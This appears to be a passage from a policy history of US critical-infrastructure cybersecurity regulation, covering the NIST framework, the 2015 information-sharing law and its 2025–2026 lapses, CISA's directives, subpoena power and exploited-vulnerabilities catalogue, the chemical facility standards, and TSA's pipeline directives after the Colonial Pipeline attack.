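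Congress was also poorly organised to settle the dispute. Lieberman, Rockefeller and Feinstein chaired three committees with a stake in the subject, while the sponsors of SECURE IT included the senior Republicans on eight committees and subcommittees. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison complained that many of these panels had never worked on the Lieberman-Collins bill. Collins found this ironic, because the bill's sponsors had made the latest changes to satisfy the people now complaining. Unrelated disputes also got in the way. In a statement from his office, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had tried to broker a compromise, blamed the August defeat partly on a Republican attempt to attach a repeal of Obama's health care law.

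A disaster might have led Congress to pass standards in 2012, though we can't test this. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued binding orders within weeks. The United States had not had a comparable attack by 2012, and the bill failed despite a warning from the Defense Secretary and the support of a Senate majority.

### Order 13636 and the NIST framework

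Obama turned to executive action, signing Executive Order 13636 in February 2013. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, to produce a voluntary cybersecurity framework within a year. It also directed regulators to check their existing rules against the framework, and Homeland Security to list the infrastructure where an attack could be catastrophic. As Lieberman had pointed out, the president could not offer companies protection from lawsuits or change the laws on sharing information, so the order gave companies less incentive to cooperate than the bill would have.

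NIST published the framework in February 2014, after workshops with industry. It is a method for managing risk, and it contains few technical instructions of its own. The first version sorted security work into five functions:

- Identify: know which systems, data and suppliers the organisation depends on, and what threatens them.
- Protect: limit who can reach those systems, train staff and keep software up to date.
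- Detect: notice an attack when it happens.
- Respond: contain the attack and tell the people who need to know.
- Recover: restore service and learn from what went wrong.

Each function divides into more specific outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of devices, with references to existing standards that explain how to achieve them. A water utility using the framework, for example, would first write a current profile, which records the outcomes it already achieves. It would then write a target profile based on its own risks, budget and legal duties. If only the target profile included testing backups, the utility would add that to its list of work. It would then rank the gaps and pay to close the most important ones first.

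The framework also has four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", which describe how systematically an organisation manages cyber risk. An organisation at the lowest tier deals with problems as they come up, while one at the highest keeps adjusting its defences as threats change. NIST did not intend the tiers as grades, and a small company may reasonably decide that a higher one is not worth the money. A second version in 2024 added a sixth function, Govern, which covers how an organisation's leaders set policy and assign responsibility.

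This flexibility made the framework acceptable to industries as different as banking and farming. The framework also gave companies and their suppliers a common vocabulary. In the earlier example of two connected firms, a shared method could help each firm check that its partner was protecting itself. But it does not help with a firm that finds protection too expensive even when its partner is secure. Such a firm can write an accurate profile with a low target, meet that target, and still endanger others.

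### Nobody knew who was using it

In 2015 GAO found that Homeland Security was promoting the framework without measuring whether the promotion worked. In 2018 it found that most sectors had taken steps to encourage adoption, but that none of the lead agencies had measured how many companies in their sectors had adopted the framework. Two years later, 12 organisations told GAO that using the framework had helped them to some degree, for example in identifying their risks. The agencies were still not collecting such results across whole sectors, and cited the lack of precise measures and the framework's voluntary nature.

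By 2022 the lead agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of the 16 sectors and had taken first steps in four more. The best evidence of improvement came from the water sector, where the Environmental Protection Agency found that use of recommended security controls had risen by about 32 per cent among 146 utilities that had requested and received assessments. This is encouraging, but utilities that asked for help were probably keener than average, and nobody compared them with similar utilities that had not. They were also a small fraction of the country's tens of thousands of water systems, and the figure does not show whether attacks did less damage.

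The framework may have done more good than these reviews could detect, because agencies had little power to make companies answer a survey. The framework's design also made adoption hard to measure. Each company set its own target, so "adoption" could mean anything from a thorough overhaul to a quick run through a checklist. In 2014, the federal government could have defined a minimum level of use and arranged to collect data from a sample of companies while keeping the framework voluntary. A voluntary standard for AI developers will have the same problem unless its designers decide, before publishing it, what counts as adoption and who will check.

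### How the 2015 information-sharing law works

After rejecting standards, Congress returned to information sharing. The House passed another bill in 2013, but Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance that summer made it harder to pass a law that sent more private data to the government. In June 2015 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2015) told senators that it "strongly supports" the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The Senate passed the bill on 27 October (Business Roundtable, *BRT Applauds Senate for Passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA)*, 2015), and Obama signed the final version that December.

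Suppose a bank discovers that an email to its staff links to a website that installs malicious software. The law authorises the bank to monitor its own systems for such threats, or to have another company do so. The website's address is a threat indicator, a technical sign that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. The bank may share the address, and the steps it took to block the attack, with other companies or the government. Before doing so, it must remove personal information not directly related to the threat, such as the name of the customer whose account the attacker copied.

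The bank gets several protections in return. Customers and business partners can't successfully sue it for monitoring or sharing that follows the law's rules, and exchanging the information with a rival bank doesn't break antitrust law. The public can't obtain the information through freedom of information requests. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the law also restricts how regulators can use what companies share, which addressed one of the fears that had kept companies from sharing since the 1990s. The protections don't extend to the breach itself, so customers can still sue over it if the bank's carelessness let the attacker in.

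The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated exchange for this purpose, now through CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains how it works. An organisation signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. When a participant or a government agency submits an indicator, such as the address of a malicious website, the exchange sends it to the others, whose equipment can block the site without waiting for a person to read an email. The exchange settled the 2012 argument largely in favour of a civilian portal that quickly passes information on to other agencies.

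The 2015 law does not require anyone to share information or act on what they receive. The 2012 bill had combined legal protection for sharing with security standards, so senators who wanted the protection had a reason to accept the standards. The 2015 law gave companies the protection on its own, which left anyone who later proposed standards with less to offer them.

### Participation after 2020

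The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators passing through the automated exchange had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. One important cause was that a federal agency that had supplied many of them stopped, citing security concerns about the transfer. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. Neither problem had much to do with companies' legal fears, which the law was meant to remove.

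The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, used the official reviews in June 2026 to argue against renewing the law. By 2024, participation had fallen 65 per cent from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 non-federal participants. The ISAC for financial services alone had 200 members in 2004, although an industry body that joins the exchange can pass its indicators on to many companies. Indicator volume recovered in 2024, but a single private platform supplied 89 per cent of the public collection. Many recipients ignored the feed because the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them safely.

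This is strong evidence that the automated exchange disappointed, but weaker evidence against the law, which also protects companies that share information by phone, through an ISAC or with the FBI. The exchange's figures don't include any of that sharing. The group also argues that companies never needed an antitrust exemption, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have long said that properly designed sharing is legal. But a policy statement by two agencies does not stop a private plaintiff from suing, so a company's lawyers may reasonably prefer a statute.

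On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the law for ten years. The signatories included the Chamber and groups from aviation, telecommunications and technology (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that advanced AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", so defenders have to share warnings faster, but will hesitate to do so without legal certainty. Supporters also cite the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), published by the law firm Wiley Rein, credits the law with strengthening that response. It quotes an FBI official praising the companies for inviting the bureau in, but the remark does not mention the law, and the companies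 might have called the FBI without it.

The law's expiry in 2025 was a rough test of how much its legal protections mattered. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies exchange threat information, had not seen "too much change" in sharing. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. The alliance's members already had contracts and habits of sharing, and companies could expect Congress to restore the protections, so the short lapse is weak evidence of what a permanent one would do. Still, the effect was smaller than warnings of a collapse in sharing had suggested. The legal protection probably helps a little, especially with cautious newcomers, but matters less than having useful information and the staff to handle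 it.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the law a ten-year life because members had serious concerns about its powers, according to Lawfare (2025). Their main concern was privacy, but the Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the law. A 2025 review could therefore have focused on the decline of the exchange, or on whether the law's definitions cover newer targets such as industrial control systems and AI models.

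Instead the law lapsed on 30 September 2025. The bill that ended the government shutdown revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. After another gap of a few days, President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that covered the earlier lapse and ran until 30 September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Congress extended the law each time without deciding its future.

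The obstacle to a long renewal of the 2015 law is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee and voted against the 2012 bill both times. Paul will support a long renewal only with an amendment that bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The demand grew out of anger at CISA, the cybersecurity agency, for its past work on online disinformation, which the 2015 law does not govern. The law and the agency share an abbreviation, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the two. One of Peters's two renewal bills would rename the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. The Trump administration wants a simple extension, and a House committee unanimously approved a ten-year renewal.

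Blocking the cybersecurity bill in 2012 took more than 40 senators. A law with a sunset clause expires if Congress does nothing, so a single committee chairman can hold up its renewal to demand concessions on another subject. Temporary powers give Congress a reason to re-examine the evidence, which a young field like AI may need, but a law can require a review by a fixed date without making its survival depend on the outcome. Companies that must build systems around the law would then know that it would stay in force unless Congress changed it.

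The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension of the information-sharing law, but the Senate version does not. Daniel suggests renewing the current text for a medium term to give Congress time to add AI threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers. Unless Congress acts, the law's protections will end again on 11 December 2026.

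## 2018–2021: What CISA was created to do, and what it can compel

In November 2018 Congress created CISA from the National Protection and Programs Directorate, the Department of Homeland Security office that ran the government's exchange of threat information. CISA can order civilian federal departments to repair their computer systems, but it has little power to compel private companies, so it mostly advises them.

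### A new name for an old office

The *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* gave CISA's director two main tasks: to help secure the systems of civilian federal agencies, and to coordinate, with the departments that lead each sector, a national effort to protect critical infrastructure. The director must also give infrastructure owners analysis and technical help, but only "upon request".

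The act's final provisions give the Secretary of Homeland Security no new regulatory or enforcement powers and authorise no additional money. The act also leaves every other agency's authority unchanged. The Treasury therefore kept its own relations with the banks, and CISA had to coordinate the Treasury's work without being able to direct it. The White House coordinator of 1998 had the same difficulty.

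The reorganisation did give the agency a clearer focus. The old directorate had also housed a biometric identity office and the service that guards federal buildings. Congress moved the biometric office elsewhere and ordered a review of where the protective service belonged.

### The Solarium Commission's case for a stronger agency

Sixteen months later, in March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, argued that CISA was too weak for these tasks. The commission, chaired by Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, recommended more resources for CISA and a five-year term for its director. It also wanted Congress to identify "systemically important" infrastructure companies, which would have to meet security standards in return for intelligence support and some protection from lawsuits.

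This was close to the bargain that the Senate had rejected in 2012, and Congress again adopted the less contentious parts. The defence act for fiscal 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, gave CISA more authority over federal agencies, a narrow subpoena power, an office for planning with companies and an outside advisory committee. It did not give the director a fixed term or impose security duties on the most important companies. Congress also specified that the subpoena provision gave no agency new authority to set cybersecurity standards for private infrastructure, according to the notes in U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*.

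### Orders to federal agencies

CISA's strongest power is the binding operational directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must follow. A 2014 law authorised the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue these orders, and CISA now issues them for the department. The directives don't apply to national security systems, or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive on software flaws that attackers are already using.

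CISA can issue a directive before any attack occurs, and it has a faster kind for emergencies. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden a back door in network software made by SolarWinds. CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the affected products immediately.

Agencies have a legal duty to comply with CISA's directives, and CISA grants no waivers. But the 2021 directive on software flaws made agencies report their progress "without penalizing those that did not meet the deadlines", according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA could only report on that progress each year to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director and the White House budget office, which has more leverage because it influences how much an agency can spend.

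The 2021 defence act gave CISA the added power to look for intruders on a civilian agency's network without the agency's permission and without warning it first. CISA teams can also search a private company's network, but only if the company invites them.

### The subpoena

CISA scans the internet for machines with known weaknesses. It might find a serious flaw in the software of a controller that opens and closes valves. CISA can see the controller's internet address but not who owns it. The internet provider knows which customer uses the address, but privacy law restricts what the provider may tell the government without a legal order. CISA may therefore know about the flaw but be unable to warn the owner.

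Congress lets CISA use the subpoena only when it has reason to believe that a flaw relates to critical infrastructure and has been unable to identify the affected device's owner. CISA can't use the power for phones, home computers or household routers. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices, and CISA can use it to obtain only the customer's name, address, type and length of service, and telephone or subscriber number.

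CISA's *Subpoena Process* describes how the agency issues a subpoena. CISA's analysts first assess the risk, and the agency coordinates the request with the Justice Department. An official then signs the subpoena digitally so that the provider can tell it is genuine. If the provider refuses to answer, the Justice Department can ask a federal court to enforce it.

After identifying the owner, CISA has seven days to notify them. The notice must explain that replying is voluntary, and the law forbids CISA's procedures from requiring the owner to do anything about the flaw. The owner of the vulnerable machine can therefore ignore the notice, even though the internet provider, which did nothing wrong, has to answer CISA.

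Congress planned for evaluation here, which it had not done for most earlier policies. Every year, CISA must tell Congress how many subpoenas it issued, how many owners it notified and how those owners responded. It must also estimate, where practicable, how many devices became safer as a result.

| Power | Whom it binds | When CISA can use it | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding operational directive | Civilian federal agencies | When a known or suspected weakness threatens federal systems | CISA can report the agency but has no penalty to impose |
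| Hunting on federal networks | Civilian federal agencies | At any time, with or without notice | The agency has no right to refuse |
| Subpoena | Internet providers and others holding customer details | When CISA can't identify the owner of vulnerable infrastructure equipment | A federal court can enforce it |
| Technical help and hunting for companies | Nobody | When the company asks | The company carries on without help |
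| Chemical facility standards, until July 2023 | Facilities with large amounts of dangerous chemicals | When the government rated a facility as high-risk | Fines, or an order to stop operating |

CIRCIA, the 2022 law on incident reporting, adds a separate way to demand information from companies that fail to report an attack.

### Advice and planning

CISA publishes alerts about current attacks and explains how to block them. It also offers free scans of internet-facing systems to organisations that sign up, and sends them weekly reports. The scans run from outside the network, so they miss flaws detectable only from inside.

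In 2022 CISA published voluntary performance goals, a list of basic protections such as changing default passwords and keeping backups. The goals help with a weakness of the NIST framework, which leaves each company to choose its own target. A small utility that doesn't know what to aim for can start with CISA's list. But companies can ignore the list, and CISA has no right to check whether companies that claim to follow it do so.

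The planning office became the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021. CISA, other agencies and large technology and security companies use it to share information and prepare joint responses to attacks. A big software company can see attacks on thousands of its customers, so a plan that includes a few such companies may protect more organisations than CISA's staff could visit. This works only if the companies choose to share what they see. The advisory committee of outside experts gives the director recommendations, which CISA can decline.

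### The exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue

CISA uses the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of software and hardware flaws that attackers have used, both to give advice and to issue orders. It announced the catalogue on 3 November 2021, along with a directive requiring federal agencies to fix every flaw on the list (CISA, 2021). CISA adds a flaw if it has a number in the public register of vulnerabilities, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, usually an update from the maker.

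The catalogue is meant to save work. Security teams had usually ranked flaws by a severity score that does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting them. CISA reported that attackers had used fewer than 4 per cent of known flaws, and that many flaws rated "critical" had been exploited only in a laboratory. Attackers often combined several less severe flaws to get into a network.

The 2021 directive normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a recent flaw and six months to fix an older one. The two-week deadline could limit how long an agency stayed exposed, but CISA's own figures suggested that it would often come too late to prevent an attack. Of the flaws that attackers used, 42 per cent were in use on the day they became public, and half within two days.

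In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued directive 26-04, warning that AI may further shorten the time between the release of an update and the first attacks. The new directive combined and revised the 2021 one and a 2019 directive on systems that people can reach from the internet. An agency now sets its deadline by answering four questions, which Inside Privacy lists:

- Can people reach the vulnerable system from the internet?
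- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The deadlines for fixing flaws run from three days to 60, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. CISA found that only 1 per cent of the flaws in agencies' systems had to be fixed within three days, while more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines.

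### One flaw, three organisations

Suppose attackers begin exploiting a flaw in a remote-access gateway, a device that lets employees log in from home. The flaw gives them total control, they can automate the attack, and the maker has released an update. CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue. A federal agency and a water utility each have one of these gateways connected to the internet.

The federal agency has three days to install the update and check whether anyone has already broken in. CISA's guidance recommends an hour-by-hour timetable. In the first two hours, the agency works out which systems are at risk. During the rest of the first day, it copies the data in the gateway's memory, which would disappear if someone switched the device off, then installs the update and begins to isolate affected systems. On the second day, it looks for signs of an intruder, such as stolen data or access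 to other machines. By the end of the third day, it has a report on what happened and what to do next. These checks are necessary because the update stops new attackers from using the flaw but does not remove one who is already inside.

This flaw meets all four conditions, so the three-day limit clearly applies. Accounts differ on whether three are enough. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters they were, while the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes the limit as applying when a flaw meets all four. The firm called CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Butera thought agencies could meet them, and said this was why CISA had not chosen a 24-hour limit.

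The water utility has no duty to CISA. It will probably hear about the flaw, because CISA (2022) "strongly urges" all organisations to fix what is in the catalogue, and WaterISAC told its members about the new directive in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape*. If the utility has signed up for free scanning, the gateway may appear in its weekly report. If it has not, and CISA finds the gateway but does not know who owns it, CISA can subpoena the internet provider to identify the utility and then send it a notice. The utility is free to ignore all these warnings, and if its only computer specialist works part-time, they may go unread.

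CISA can't make the software maker write an update or tell its customers about the flaw. The maker may have duties to federal customers under its contracts, which the new directive requires agencies to review. A flaw normally enters the catalogue only once there is a clear remedy, so if the maker is slow to produce one, its federal customers may have no deadline to act. CISA can still order them to disconnect the product through an emergency directive.

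The software maker could have prevented the problem with better code, but it has the fewest obligations of the three. The 2012 Senate bill would not have changed this because it explicitly excluded software suppliers.

### How quickly organisations fix catalogued flaws

In 2024 the security company Bitsight studied scans of more than a million organisations. Flaws in the catalogue took a median of 174 days to fix, compared with 621 days for other flaws, according to The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*. The catalogue binds hardly any of these organisations, so the difference suggests that good information can change behaviour without compulsion.

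The catalogue can't be credited with the whole difference, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are using and that have a known remedy, and a sensible company would fix those first anyway. Comparing flaws shortly before and after CISA listed them would help isolate the catalogue's effect. Also, 174 days is nearly six months, and the fastest attackers start long before then. In January 2024, GitLab, which makes a platform for storing software code, released an update for a flaw that let attackers take over accounts. When CISA added the flaw to the catalogue almost four months later, more than 40 per cent of GitLab installations still lacked the update.

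Bitsight also found that federal agencies, for which the deadlines are compulsory, were 63 per cent more likely to meet them than other organisations. About 40 per cent of other organisations met the deadlines, so the rate for agencies would be roughly 65 per cent if the two figures are comparable. The directive probably explains part of this gap, but federal agencies also have larger security staffs than most schools and local governments, which were among the slowest in the study. CISA's dashboards also show agencies which of their machines have catalogued flaws.

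More recent results are worse. Verizon found that the more than 13,000 organisations it studied had fully fixed only 26 per cent of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, CyberScoop reported. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's medians are not comparable with Bitsight's because the two studied different organisations. The typical organisation also had more catalogued flaws to fix. The catalogue helps small security teams decide what to fix first because it is short, so it helps them less as it grows. The 2026 directive tries to restore that benefit by letting agencies put off fixing most flaws.

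### Directives without penalties

GAO reviewed the directives in February 2020 and concluded that they had strengthened federal cybersecurity. It also found that agencies often missed deadlines and that the department did not consistently check whether agencies had done what they reported.

Compliance was much worse with a December 2024 directive that required agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025, as part of a project CISA had started after the SolarWinds attack. The department's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had not put all the required settings in place by the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). In February 2026, 78 still had not. The missing protections included multi-factor authentication. The inspector general concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require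 full and timely implementation".

An agency that adopted every setting but one still failed, so the count doesn't show that 86 per cent of agencies ignored CISA. But multi-factor authentication is one of the most basic protections, and the small improvement after the deadline suggests that many agencies expected few consequences for being late.

It's less clear that penalties would solve the problem. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) examined a different order, from the White House budget office, which has much more influence over agencies than CISA does. The office had told agencies to list all their networked devices by September 2024. Two years later, only seven of 22 agencies had fully met its requirements. Agencies blamed technical problems, a lack of resources and competing priorities. The threat of a penalty wouldn't help an agency overcome the technical problems, but it might persuade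 the agency's leaders to pay for the work.

The type of order may affect compliance as much as the penalty does. Installing an update for a named flaw is a limited job, and CISA can often see from outside whether an agency has done it. New login settings affect every employee and may stop old software from working. Agencies seem to do better with orders to install updates than with orders to change login settings, though neither carries a fine. However, the figures for the two kinds of order count different things, and their quality is uncertain. Agencies report on catalogued flaws largely through a federal monitoring programme that CISA runs, and GAO has recommended that CISA fix problems with the programme's data.

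Outside experts still value directives. In October 2026, a coalition asked CISA for one on federal operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes (Starks, 2026, *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). In July, attackers had disrupted water services by changing the passwords on such equipment. The directive would protect similar equipment in federal buildings and laboratories but would not apply to the water companies that the attackers hit.

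### Do companies trust CISA because it does not regulate them?

CISA's leaders have often presented its lack of power over companies as an advantage. A hospital in the middle of a ransomware attack needs help quickly, but if the agency offering it could later fine the hospital for poor security, the hospital's lawyers might advise against calling. Other victims would then not learn how the attackers got in. The ISACs sometimes found it harder to trust a lead agency that was also their regulator, which supports this argument.

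However, companies keep quiet even when no regulator is involved. The FBI doesn't regulate hospitals or factories, but most victims of the Hive gang did not report the attack to law enforcement. Keeping CISA out of regulation removes one reason for silence, but companies still fear lawsuits and embarrassment.

Congress could also protect companies' secrets without keeping the agency weak. Under the subpoena law, CISA may use the information it obtains only for cybersecurity, may share it with other agencies only under strict conditions, and must destroy personal details within six months unless the person agrees otherwise. A similar limit could bar an agency's emergency helpers from passing what they learn to its inspectors. Companies would have to trust that limit, and the agency may need to respect it for years before they do.

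### The chemical facility standards

CISA did regulate one private industry. Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006 because it worried that terrorists could steal chemicals for a bomb or release a toxic cloud. The 2018 act put the programme inside CISA, so for almost five years the same agency inspected some companies and offered voluntary help to the rest.

A facility that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it. The government then identified the high-risk facilities and sorted them into four tiers. Each of these facilities wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance-based standards on matters such as controlling entry, checking employees' backgrounds and protecting computers. Officials could not reject a plan for lacking a particular measure, such as a certain kind of fence. Inspectors checked that the plan was adequate and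 that the facility followed it. Public water systems were exempt, even those that stored large amounts of chlorine.

The programme began badly, as Senator Grassley pointed out in the 2012 debate. In 2013 GAO estimated that officials might need another seven to nine years to review the backlog of plans. The department cleared it faster than that, which suggests that a slow regulator can improve given enough time and attention from Congress. Even then, GAO found that the department was not measuring how much the programme reduced facilities' vulnerability to attack.

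The chemical industry's support for the programme is good evidence that a company can work with an agency that inspects it. When the programme came up for renewal in 2023, the main chemical trade associations lobbied to keep it, because companies had already paid to comply and the rules made their competitors pay too. The standards also let each facility choose its methods, and the law kept security plans secret. These features made the programme far less threatening than the rigid regulation that business groups had warned about in 2012.

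Inspections also found problems that companies had not fixed themselves. CISA reported that more than a third of inspections found at least one gap in a facility's security, even though the facilities knew that inspectors were coming and that they could be fined. An agency that relies on companies to volunteer information would probably have missed many of these gaps, including those the companies did not know about.

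However, the facilities had to hand over their plans, so their cooperation doesn't show that a regulated company would voluntarily call CISA after an embarrassing breach, which is what defenders of the advisory model care about. Companies also find it easier to discuss fences and locks than a theft of customers' data. The chemical programme is therefore better evidence for the claim that inspections can work than for the claim that they don't harm voluntary reporting.

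An agency that compels disclosure must also protect what it collects. In January 2024, hackers broke into the CISA system that held the facilities' security plans, through a remote-access product made by Ivanti. CISA had added flaws in that product to its own catalogue about two weeks earlier. It found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but it had to warn the facilities that the hackers might have seen the data.

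By then the programme had ended. Its legal authority expired in July 2023. The House had voted almost unanimously to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul, who is now holding up a long-term renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. CISA still offers chemical companies free advice, but it can't require them to have a security plan or insist on an inspection. Comparing the same facilities before and after the lapse would be a good test of whether the rules had made them safer, but CISA can now do this only if the companies let its inspectors in.

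## 2021–2024: Binding rules, one sector at a time

On 7 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company received a ransom demand and shut down its 5,500-mile system, which supplied nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The disruption lasted about a week and set off panic buying at gas stations, E&E News reported. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Homeland Security agency that screens airline passengers, issued the first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. Other agencies later tried to impose rules on water and telecommunications, with much less success.

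The attackers, affiliates of a Russia-based group called DarkSide, had locked files on Colonial's office network. The company had no evidence that the attackers had reached the separate network that controls the pipeline. Parfomak and Jaikaran (2021), in *Pipeline Cybersecurity*, describe the shutdown as a precaution. The operators feared the infection might cross to the control network by a route they didn't know about, so they disconnected the two networks, which stopped the flow of fuel.

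Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told Congress that the attackers had come in through an old remote-access system that the company's IT staff did not know about. The system required only a password, which the attackers had, according to PubKGroup's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends shutdown and ransom payment in congressional hearing*. Requiring a second proof of identity would probably have stopped that login.

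TSA had been trying since 2020 to schedule a voluntary, in-depth review of Colonial's cybersecurity. The company put it off because of a headquarters move and the pandemic, and the two sides had tentatively discussed a date in mid-May, according to Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021). Nobody knows whether the review would have found the forgotten system. Colonial had hired four outside firms to assess its security over the previous four years and had raised its IT spending by about half, but its staff still did not know about the system.

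### Pipeline security before the attack

TSA had the legal power to regulate pipelines. Congress made it responsible for pipeline security in 2001, and a 2007 law told it to issue regulations if it judged them appropriate. Instead it wrote voluntary guidelines with the industry's help. Jack Fox, who ran the pipeline programme from 2002 to 2016, thought this was faster. If TSA wanted a company to do something differently, Fox said, "we could have that change the next day with one phone call."

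The programme had few people to make such calls. It had 14 staff in 2013, one in 2014 and six from 2015 to 2018, according to GAO's December 2018 review. Fox had tried to hire a couple of cybersecurity specialists in 2008 but never got them. Six of the ten pipeline operators GAO interviewed doubted that TSA's staff and contractors knew enough to assess cybersecurity fully.

TSA also let companies decide which of their facilities were critical, and it inspected only those. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems reported having no critical facilities. TSA officials said they had questioned these companies closely and that the companies had enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one site. That may be true of some, but three of the ten operators told GAO that others might be exploiting vague definitions to avoid inspection.

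In 2018 TSA reported that 80 per cent of the operators in its 23 corporate reviews complied with the voluntary standards, according to a letter from the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. But a consultant told the Washington Post that TSA's assessors accepted general answers without following up. GAO found that TSA had not tracked for five years whether companies acted on its recommendations. Without that record, TSA could not show that Fox's phone calls worked.

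### The emergency directives

The law lets TSA's administrator issue a security directive immediately if transport security requires it. According to TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, the agency can then skip public notice and comment, and any cost-benefit analysis that an executive order would otherwise require. This power explains how TSA could act in weeks. In 2012, the Senate had bargained over standards for months and failed to pass them.

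TSA's first directive, in May 2021, required operators of critical pipelines to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents to CISA within 12 hours. They also had 30 days to compare their defences with the voluntary guidelines and report the gaps. Every operator did so, according to TSA. Companies could provide the required information and plan without changing their equipment.

The second directive, in July, went much further. It required operators to take specific measures against ransomware and other known threats, write a recovery plan and have an outside party review the design of their networks. TSA kept the text confidential so that attackers could not study it. According to Dragos (2023), an industrial security company, the confidentiality also made it hard for operators to get help, because they could not freely share the document with the contractors and vendors who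 maintained their systems.

### The industry's objections

In August 2021 seven trade associations, among them GPA Midstream (2021), warned TSA that operators might have to choose between obeying the directive and running their pipelines safely. They were still waiting for answers to their technical questions as the deadlines approached. TSA's administrator had told senators that secret intelligence was the reason for the urgency, but the agency had not shared it with the companies expected to defend themselves. Some operators ran a single network for pipelines and other businesses in several countries, and had to guess how much of it the directive covered.

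Multi-factor authentication would have been a sensible requirement for Colonial's remote-access system. But many of the small computers built into pipeline equipment can't easily support it, according to Dragos, which sells security services to pipeline companies. An operator told to use it everywhere might have to replace working equipment. The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism* (2022) quoted Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, as saying TSA had "screwed this up". Dragos had a commercial interest in the rules, but other specialists made the same complaint.

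The directive let operators propose alternative measures, and TSA received 380 such requests, nearly four for each of the about 100 facilities the directives covered. By July 2022 it had processed 41, according to Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives* (2022). Operators had also sent fewer than ten warnings that a measure might disrupt their operations. The federal pipeline safety regulator examined these and found no real risk of disruption in any.

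These figures are much stronger evidence that the rules were too detailed than that they were dangerous. They don't rule out danger, since an operator who feared that a change would break something could ask for an alternative and leave the equipment alone while waiting. In 2012 Senator Mikulski had predicted that Congress would over-regulate if it waited for a disaster. Instead, an agency over-regulated and then spent a year correcting the mistake.

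### The 2022 rewrite

In July 2022 TSA replaced the second directive with a performance-based one (TSA, 2022). It required, among other results, that the control network keep running safely if attackers take over the office network, which Colonial had not been confident of achieving. An operator might meet this by installing equipment that lets data leave the control network but not enter it, or by rehearsing how to run the pipeline by hand. An old controller that doesn't support multi-factor authentication might be acceptable behind a gateway that does.

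Each operator writes a plan for reaching the required results. TSA approves the plan, and its inspectors then check whether the operator has followed it. TSA (2026) says this is meant to remove "subjectivity from the process". Because TSA has to approve the plan, the arrangement is closer to the chemical facility standards than to the NIST framework.

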